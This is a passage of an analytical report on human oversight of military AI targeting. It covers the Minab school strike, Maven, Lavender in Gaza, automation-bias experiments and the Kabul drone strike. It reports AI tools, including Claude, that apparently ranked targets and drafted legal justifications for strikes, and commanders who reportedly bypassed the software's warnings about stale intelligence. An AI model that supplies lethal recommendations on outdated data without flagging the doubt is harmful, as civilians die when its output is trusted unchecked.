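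Crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to catch an error. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their ability to keep track of aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills". Crews could pass such drills without ever practising a situation in which they should doubt what the screen showed.

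The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, sharing more data between air-defence systems and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Around 2006 the Army tested new software that was supposed to correct many of the faults. Hawley, whose team took part, reported that wrongful engagements and the conditions that led to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The troops were also poorly trained, which made it hard to judge how much the new software had helped. Even so, the formal request to release the software mostly did not address the human errors that the test had exposed.

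### The Pentagon's independent testers

A military service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to play down a bad test. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the services would check their work. Each service still has its own test organisation, but the office oversees operational tests of important weapons and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) describes the failures that led Congress to create the office, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that did badly in its tests.

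On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the original posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In his memo, Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he predicted savings of $300 million a year. In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) cited unnamed sources who said that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project, had also partly prompted the decision.

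A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the weapons on its list (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 30 June 2026). Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO reported that the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026. More of the growth was in space and cyber work than in land warfare, which had fallen from 19 posts to 5.

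The office's list of programmes shrank from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Some removals were routine, as when a programme ended or merged with another. But the office also oversaw few programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for those that should finish within five years. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported from the audit that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes as of February 2026. Staff feared that the services would use the fast track to avoid operational testing.

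Defense News attributes the gap to the cuts, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison, and the law does not expressly place fast-track programmes under the office. The published figures also do not show how many of the 110 involve AI. The warnings come largely from staff who have lost colleagues and have an interest in a bigger office, and the auditors identified a risk but no faulty weapon that had been missed. However, their evidence of lost expertise is specific. It includes gaps in electronic warfare, which covers jamming, one of the most likely ways for an enemy to defeat an autonomous weapon.

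The rank of the office's staff may matter as well as their number. The office's deputy directors used to have roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. Hegseth's order abolished those posts, and more junior staff took on the deputies' work in addition to their own. In the Patriot case, testers reported problems that others set aside, and junior officials will probably find it harder to prevent that.

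The office may have to shrink further. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), part of the Pentagon's budget request, lists $336.1 million for the operational testing account in 2026 and $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds. Congress may choose a different figure, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the 2027 spending bill (2026) was still awaiting a committee vote in mid-November. Meanwhile, a Senate draft of the separate defence policy bill would give the office new duties in testing autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

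Outsiders can also see much less of the test results. By the end of July 2026, the office had taken all of its unclassified annual reports off its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded in a letter that Hegseth restore them (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies online (POGO, 2026), but these don't cover the office's future assessments of weapons.

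### Whether testing costs lives

In November 2025 Hegseth told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is serious, because while testers examine a new defence against drones, soldiers in the field have an older one or none, and some of them may die. Those deaths will not appear in any test report. Officials who judge weapons have the same incentive to wait as those who authorise software.

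Some evidence supports this argument. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the largest US weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Testing is part of the reason, according to an earlier GAO study that Military.com covered in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*.

GAO replies that the Pentagon tests too late, and that cutting tests would not address the larger causes of delay. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 fast-track programmes started with technology that was not ready, so engineers had to finish developing it on a schedule meant for building the weapon. GAO recommended that testers join a programme at the start and test each new version, when faults are still cheap to fix. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one. Warren and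 Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of them.

Early testing would probably save time on most programmes, but it doesn't help a commander who needs a system this month. The decision then depends on what the troops have now and on what a mistake would do. A ship's crew might reasonably accept a boat detector after 60 trials without an error if an alert only turns a camera and the lookouts stay at their posts. For a weapon that can fire on its own near airliners, 60 trials would be far too few, and even 3,000 might not be enough. The commander would have to keep the weapon away from the airliners or require a person to approve each shot.

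## Approving each use in targeting

When a commander doubts a system's error rate, the usual safeguard is to have a person approve each strike. The protection this gives depends on what the person can see, how long they have to decide and who else has checked the target. US joint doctrine arranges the checks in a six-phase targeting cycle, and NATO uses a similar one.

### One strike, from objective to assessment

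Suppose a militia is firing rockets at a port, and an analyst proposes bombing its apparent rocket store, a warehouse on the edge of a town. The targeting cycle starts before this proposal, when the commander sets objectives, such as stopping the rocket fire within a week, and tells the staff which kinds of target matter most. These would include rocket stores but probably not the militia's recruiting office.

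In target development, analysts build a file with the warehouse's coordinates, its function, the evidence that the militia uses it, and the expected effect of destroying it. Other intelligence staff then "vet" the file by checking whether the evidence supports the description. Operations staff and lawyers "validate" the target by checking that it still serves the objectives and that the law and the rules of engagement allow an attack.

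AI has probably changed this phase more than any other. CSIS reports that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. Object-recognition software marks possible targets on live video with a yellow box. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, described its map as "Google Earth for war". She said white dots on the map hold details such as coordinates and whether an object is friend or foe. In February 2024, after strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, the US military said publicly for the first time that such software had helped find specific targets, according to Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties.

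The staff also compares the coordinates with the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. Software can check a thousand coordinates in seconds, but only against existing entries. If nobody has recorded that a clinic opened in the warehouse last year, the check will find no problem.

Staff then prepare a collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of civilian harm. The American method has five levels. Staff first confirm that they have identified the target and look for civilians or protected buildings within reach of the weapon's effects. If they find a bakery next door, they consider a smaller bomb, a different angle or a strike at night. At the fifth level, they estimate casualties from the size and use of the buildings and the time of day. The method does not cover unexpected passers-by, a bomb that misses, or the explosion of rockets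 stored in the warehouse.

The estimate also assumes that the analysts have identified the target correctly. If the warehouse is really a furniture workshop, the staff will not count its workers as civilians, and could forecast no civilian deaths from a strike that kills all of them. Better blast-modelling software would not correct this error.

A military lawyer then advises on distinction, proportionality and precautions. According to Air Force Times, Maven has used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. This saves the lawyer some writing, but the lawyer then has to look for reasons to disagree with the draft. A draft that set out the strongest objections to the strike would be more useful.

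The commander who approves the strike normally sees a summary of this work. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, users compare ways to attack a target by time, distance and fuel, which helps them choose an aircraft. But to decide whether the building is still a rocket store, the commander needs to know the date of the latest image and whether any analyst disagreed. The commander also needs to know whether the sources are independent, because three data feeds that repeat the same old database entry are only one piece of evidence.

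During execution, the duty to call off an unlawful attack only helps if the people carrying out the attack can see what is wrong. A pilot circling overhead might notice children near the target, but a ship's crew that launches a cruise missile from several hundred kilometres away probably won't.

The targeting cycle ends with assessment. Cohen describes three stages of it in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence to judge what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Software can compare images from before and after an attack, but if a target listed as a rocket store turns out to have been a workshop, someone has to find out why it was listed that way and correct every database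 with the same mistake.

### Who has to approve

Rules of engagement can move a decision up or down the chain of command. They may let a colonel approve a strike on an isolated rocket launcher but require a general's approval for one on a warehouse near a bakery. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them. It's unclear from the approval rate alone whether his approval was a formality or his officers had dropped weak proposals before he saw them.

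A higher-ranking approver usually has more lawyers and analysts, while a lower-ranking one acts faster and may know the area better. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets, according to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel. The effect on civilians depends on which checks the lower-ranking approvers still have.

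Where the rules set a casualty threshold, the collateral damage estimate determines who must approve a strike. If software estimates zero deaths when the true figure is twelve, the general who should have made the decision may never see the proposal. That is a good reason to test estimating software thoroughly, as the revoked 2024 framework required.

If a truck carrying a rocket launcher leaves the warehouse and could disappear within ten minutes, the staff switches to a faster sequence that American doctrine calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The law still requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, but less is feasible in ten minutes. They can't wait hours for another agency to vet the file, so a lawyer in the operations room advises aloud and the staff makes a quick damage estimate. Commanders can agree beforehand what evidence they will need for a launcher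 and who may approve the strike.

AI can help a great deal here, because combining radar, video and intercepted messages takes much of the time. The warehouse, by contrast, will still be there tomorrow, so a staff that rushes its target file to meet a campaign quota or deadline has created the urgency itself.

### How review time shrinks

If *r* reviewers each work *h* hours a day and split *n* nominated targets among them, the average time for each target is 60*rh* ÷ *n* minutes. Ten reviewers who each work ten hours have 6,000 minutes in total.

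| Targets nominated in a day | Ten reviewers | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 hours each | 12 minutes each |
| 200 | 30 minutes each | 3 minutes each |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes each | 36 seconds each |

The last column matches a reported staffing level. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported that Central Command's civilian-harm team had gone from ten people to one. The table shows how little one specialist could do if they had to review every proposal. It doesn't show how long anyone actually spent on a target in Iran, because the civilian-harm team was never the only group checking targets.

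Reviewers can spend less time on each target without spending less time on analysis. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software, people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. At that rate, a two-hour review included less than four minutes of analysis, so six minutes with the data already on the screen would be an improvement. Cukor's percentages are rough and he has an obvious interest in the project, but anyone who has had to copy coordinates between systems will recognise the problem. The gain disappears if the evidence that matters is outside the system, because the reviewer then needs time to find it.

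A staff with 1,000 nominations can check fewer of them thoroughly instead of giving each one six minutes. If a thorough check takes 45 minutes, ten reviewers can do 133 in a day and leave the rest for later. Commanders would then strike fewer targets than the software proposes, and in a fast campaign that may be the hardest choice to defend to their superiors.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

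Israel has used at least two systems at this stage. In November 2023 the Israeli military's website said the Gospel uses automatic tools to produce targets quickly and gives recommendations to an analyst. The stated goal was for the machine's recommendation to match the person's identification completely. That goal is worrying if taken literally, because a reviewer is useful mainly when the two differ. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war.

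The most serious allegations concern Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army relied on it after a sample suggested it was right about 90% of the time. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each one, mostly to check that the target was a man. Two said the army had permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

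If all of those figures were correct, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the people on the list, and one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours. The 3,700 is not a count of wrongful deaths, because the army did not strike everyone Lavender marked. Other officers may have taken longer than 20 seconds per person.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets legal and policy requirements. It also denied carrying out strikes when it expected excessive civilian harm.

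Part of this reply is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The speaker, an officer who had led AI work in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described software that found new suspects by their similarity to known Hamas members. He also said that people made the decisions. The central dispute is whether their checks were real during the Gaza war. Israel has not published the records that could settle it, such as those showing how many names analysts rejected and how long they took.

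### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that draws on Reuters, puts the campaign's total at 13,500 US strikes and reports that Maven supported almost all of them. Senior officials said Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The military confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

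A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but staff may have prepared many of the files long before the war. That makes the failure at Minab, a town in southern Iran, harder to excuse, because the target was a building that had stood there for years.

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead, including at least 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths and concluded that two US cruise missiles had hit the school. Weapons experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that only the US is known to have among the countries in the war. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, but satellite images show a wall separating the two by 2016 and brightly coloured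 school walls in 2018.

Unnamed people briefed on a preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that Central Command officers made the target coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report relaying US coverage, an American analyst had noticed the building's new use in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no link to the main database. Ardent (2026), in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the internal review said that Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day. They also said that some staff trusted those recommendations too much and that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site.

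The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike" and that an outside investigation was under way. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and later said old intelligence or an American mistake might have played a part. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders make those decisions, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

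Early reports gave Claude a larger role than later ones did. The Decoder wrote that Claude, working inside Maven, had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the targets. Maven combines image recognition, databases and language models, so a recommendation from Maven may not have come from Claude.

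The military's records already had the wrong label for the school, and no published account suggests that AI mistook it for a barracks in an image. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven passed that label on in a list of recommended targets, and some of the staff trusted the label more because it appeared there. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people. People may have made the first error, but the software seems to have affected how likely anyone was to catch it.

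The sources disagree about whether there was a warning. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the target-development platform repeatedly alerted users to verify old intelligence again, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared to only some people. If nobody saw a warning, engineers need to add one, but if commanders saw it and went ahead, they need a rule that stops the strike until someone has checked a recent image.

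The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. It can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person has to correct them to keep the same mistake from reaching another system. The changes would probably have helped at Minab if the account of a missing warning is right, but they would have helped much less if the problem was that commanders were rushing.

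Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) and Amnesty International both argue that US forces failed in their duty to take feasible precautions, which is the most obvious legal problem with the strike. A strike based on a reasonable mistake can be lawful, but their argument is strong because the target was fixed and there were years of satellite images. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. That is harder to prove because international criminal law normally requires intent.

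The assessment was also left unfinished. Cohen reported that analysts had completed the first two stages within a week, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage. Sources told CNN that Central Command had shared the investigators' findings with only a handful of officers, so commanders who were still approving strikes could not use them.

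### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In the largest experiment with a military theme, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how they described the adviser and measured what participants knew about AI.

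People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among people who knew the most. A short course could therefore make operators trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. The participants were members of the public identifying pictures at home, so the general pattern is more useful to an army than the exact size of the effect.

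People also defer to machines in simulations where a mistake would kill someone. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had participants decide whether to fire on simulated targets they had glimpsed, then had a robot give them advice that was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

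Random advice is a harsh test, since few armies would field a system that unreliable. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and used a language model that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In their first experiment, access to the model raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 when they were wrong, compared with people working alone. People who used the model were also more confident, even after its errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure in a second experiment and with payment and feedback in a third.

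Professionals do better, but wrong AI advice still misleads them. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their overall performance, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors worse. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had already taken a course in using AI. Those whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in half of their cases scored 73% on diagnosis, while those who received advice without these errors scored 85%.

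The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions. Requiring some of them to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong led them to accept more wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An officer who can approve a target with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it will probably approve more targets.

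None of these experiments used officers approving real strikes. On a targeting staff, colleagues and lawyers may notice what one person misses, and officers know that lives depend on their decisions. But they may also be exhausted, and anyone who disagrees has to object in front of a superior. The experiments are good evidence that human checks can fail in predictable ways, but they don't show how often checks fail at Central Command.

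### Whether approval becomes a formality

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab reporting and the experiments both support this concern. But people made terrible targeting mistakes before this software existed, often because they misidentified the target. In 1999 American bombers destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency after relying on poor maps and databases that showed the embassy at its old address.

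AI could catch some of these mistakes. In 2022 Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation, proposed using it to alert staff when recent images differ from those used for a collateral damage estimate. A similar comparison at Minab might have shown the new wall and the playground. Fatigue doesn't affect software when it checks hundreds of buildings, and it can search public listings that analysts don't have time to read.

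There is little evidence that fielded systems already identify targets better than people. Air Force Times reports that, in figures published in 2024, Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has improved since, and those figures are weak evidence of how well a person and a machine work together. There is also no public comparison of civilian deaths per strike with and without Maven, which would be the most useful evidence for either side.

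A shorter review can be safe if the software makes few enough mistakes. Suppose 2% of nominated targets are wrong, and a thorough review catches 80% of those errors while a hurried one catches 30%. The thorough review would let through 4 errors in every 1,000 nominations and the hurried one 14. The hurried review would do as well only if the share of wrong nominations fell from 2% to just under 0.6%. Even then, a force that struck ten times as many targets would hit ten times as many wrong ones.

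How commanders use the time AI saves them matters as much as the software's accuracy. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. A force could use that gain to check each target more carefully, to strike more targets, or to employ fewer people. In Iran, the tenfold rise in targets and the cuts to the civilian-harm team suggest that the United States mostly chose speed and smaller staffs.

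Commanders could test their reviews by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the staff catches. If reviewers spending six minutes on each file missed most of the errors, the force would have a reason to slow down to avoid hitting another school.

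## Where written rules fall short, and what could replace them

If an order requires a person to approve every strike, an investigator can easily check whether an officer clicked "approve", but the order doesn't specify how much the officer must know before approving. Instructions about military AI often have this problem, and stricter wording only sometimes solves it.

### Rules and standards

A rule fixes the answer in advance. A soldier told "do not fire within 500 metres of a hospital" only has to measure a distance. A standard, such as "take feasible precautions to spare civilians", sets an aim and leaves the person applying it to work out what it requires. Military instructions usually mix the two. Directive 3000.09 uses a rule to exempt some weapons from senior review, but its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a standard.

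The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why rules can't settle every case. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty about what general words cover "open texture" and gave two reasons for it. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided how to weigh their aims in cases they never considered. The town wanted a quiet park, but it hadn't considered whether quiet mattered more than letting children play with toy cars.

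Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, compared rules with standards in a 1992 article. He argued that officials decide what a rule requires before people act and what a standard requires afterwards, so rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce. Suppose lawyers need 400 hours to write a rule for using a drone near roads and 40 hours to write a standard, and each decision takes an hour longer under the standard. The rule saves time once the force has made more than 360 decisions. Rules therefore suit choices that officers face every day in much the same form, while standards suit rare and varied ones.

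AI affects both sides of this calculation. A staff that uses it may make many more decisions, which favours rules. But software updates and enemy countermeasures make rules outdated sooner, so lawyers have to keep rewriting them.

### A definition that engineers can design around

Tan discusses Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise targets, track them and coordinate attacks as a group. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous and exempt them from senior review.

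There is no evidence that Anduril chose this arrangement to avoid review, and having a person decide on each target presumably fits the directive's purpose. But a company that did want to avoid review could sell a drone with the same abilities and leave only that decision to a person.

A drone's category can also depend on how a particular unit used it. The Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 says human operators carry out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described the Kargu-2's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

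### A case nobody foresaw

An operator may send a semi-autonomous weapon against a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

If the drones may pursue tanks after the formation splits up, they could attack a tank that was never part of it, or one whose crew is trying to surrender. If they may not, an enemy can defeat the weapon by driving in different directions. The Pentagon could limit the pursuit to, say, two kilometres and 30 minutes from the original sighting. That would settle this case, but the Pentagon could write such a limit only because Tan had already thought of the case.

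Sometimes the person on duty has to recognise a situation the designers did not anticipate. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

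### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation from Kabul airport, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, an American drone team trying to prevent another attack killed ten civilians. Seven were children, the youngest two years old, according to CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. AI had no publicly known part in the decision, but the team relied on the kinds of checks that staffs now apply to targets proposed by software.

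General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, said in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that leaders at the airport and in the strike cell received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, some of them conflicting. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. As many as six drones were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K planners.

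At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at the compound. The men inside collected a bag and drove off, and the drones followed. At 9:35 the car reached another compound that housed the office of Nutrition and Education International, the American aid organisation that employed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi. Late in the morning, the men unloaded bags and jugs there. Around the same time, the team received a report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul. In the afternoon, men loaded the car with items the team took for explosives.

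Ahmadi then dropped off his passengers. At 4:51 p.m. he backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come all day. A man approached, and the team assumed he was an accomplice. Two minutes later they fired a single Hellfire missile.

The team had taken sensible precautions. They compared the video with other intelligence, waited for the car to stop, looked for civilians and set the missile to explode inside the car. The commander of the strike cell had authority to fire under self-defence rules of engagement, and the team required "reasonable certainty" that the threat was real. Before an ordinary counterterrorism strike, analysts would have spent days or longer studying the suspect's habits, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

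McKenzie said both that the strike was not rushed and that the team was under extreme time pressure. Both can be true because the team watched the car for eight hours but the courtyard for only two minutes. The eight hours also provided less independent evidence than it might seem, because once the team suspected the car, they could interpret every bag and stop as part of a plot. Investigators later decided that the large fireball after the strike probably came from a propane tank igniting behind the car, but at the time it seemed to confirm that the car had carried explosives.

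Analysts reported within minutes of the strike that civilians might have died, and within three hours they assessed that it had killed at least three children. Common Dreams quoted those findings from The New York Times, which had obtained parts of Central Command's investigation. Officials still defended the strike for more than two weeks, and General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, called it "righteous". McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, after New York Times journalists established that Ahmadi was an aid worker.

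Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered another review. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part directly. The Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of his classified report, blames a combination of execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war and considered the choice of rules of engagement "understandable" given what the team knew.

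Said told reporters that the video showed at least one child two minutes before the team fired. The operators missed the child, who he said was not "100 percent obvious" even to investigators with time to look. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. Army Times' *No military personnel will be punished for Afghanistan air strike* (2021) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman attributed the deaths to "a breakdown in process, execution and procedural events".

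The operators in Kabul made mistakes, so the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado while following its procedures is a closer example of people following every step correctly and still reaching a wrong result. But better execution might not have saved the family in Kabul. According to AP's *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), Said found that better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike. No step in the process, as officials described it, required anyone to look for an innocent explanation. Said recommended putting someone in the strike cell to do that. That person could have asked how many other white Corollas had driven through that part of the city that morning.

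### An approval that outlives its conditions

The military's label for the school at Minab dated from when the building was part of the neighbouring naval base, according to Just Security. The label may have been correct then, but the military was still using it about ten years after a wall separated the school from the base.

CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed the software's alerts about old intelligence, according to The New Arab. If they did, the military had a renewal procedure that commanders could ignore when they were in a hurry.

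Software approvals can go out of date in the same way. If testers approve a program that recognises an enemy's trucks and the enemy then repaints them, the approval stays on file even though the evidence for it no longer applies.

### The case for rules

These failures don't show that armed forces would do better with fewer rules. People can apply rules quickly, and the team in Kabul had very little time once the car reached the courtyard. A rule requiring them to watch any new location for five minutes before firing might have let them see the children. But if the car had carried a bomb, the delay might also have let it leave for the airport, which was only minutes away. Lawyers and commanders could have weighed those risks beforehand, without the threat of an imminent explosion.

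Instructors can drill soldiers in a rule, and auditors can check afterwards whether the soldiers followed it. With AI, engineers can often build the rule into the system. They can program a drone to return to base after an hour or when it reaches the edge of an approved area, but they can't reliably program it to act only when "appropriate".

Rules also give subordinates some protection from their superiors. If a colonel orders a lieutenant to use a tool outside its approved area, the lieutenant can point to the written limit. If the instruction only requires sound judgement, the lieutenant has to argue that the colonel's judgement is poor, and will usually lose that argument.

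Finally, it is easier to blame someone for breaking a rule than for exercising poor judgement. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list. Investigators found breaches of the rules of engagement and the law of war, and the military disciplined 16 people. The investigators also applied a standard of reasonableness. *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes their conclusion that it was "unreasonable" for the commanders to think the hospital or the intended target was a lawful military objective. In the Kabul case, Said called the team's belief "not unreasonable". Two cases can't show how much written rules contributed to the difference in punishment, but a prosecutor would probably rather argue about whether a site was on a list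 than about what somebody believed.

### Who benefits from a flexible standard

Critics of standards suspect that a standard leaves the decision to whoever wants to go ahead. The Kabul strike supports that view, because the people who suspected the car also decided whether their suspicion met the standard of reasonable certainty. McKenzie expected later strikes in Afghanistan to require a higher standard.

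But people can also use discretion to be cautious, as Petrov did when he dismissed the alarm. And rules protect less than they seem to if an official can waive them. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, for example, can set aside departmental requirements for AI, so it has at least as much discretion as someone applying a standard.

The effect of a standard depends mostly on who applies it and what happens when that person is unsure. If programme managers judge whether their own systems are "reliable", and work continues unless somebody objects, projects will usually go ahead. The same standard will be much stricter if a separate official has to approve in writing and the system stays switched off until then. Armed forces could use rules to set who decides, what evidence they must see and what happens if they don't answer, and use a standard to judge each case.

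### Britain's approval tiers

Britain has put part of this approach into policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI from personnel software to weapons. The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it considers what a system does less important than how it does it. A company therefore can't avoid review just by changing a drone's label. Officials still have to judge what the policy covers, since common office tools are exempt only if their output poses little risk.

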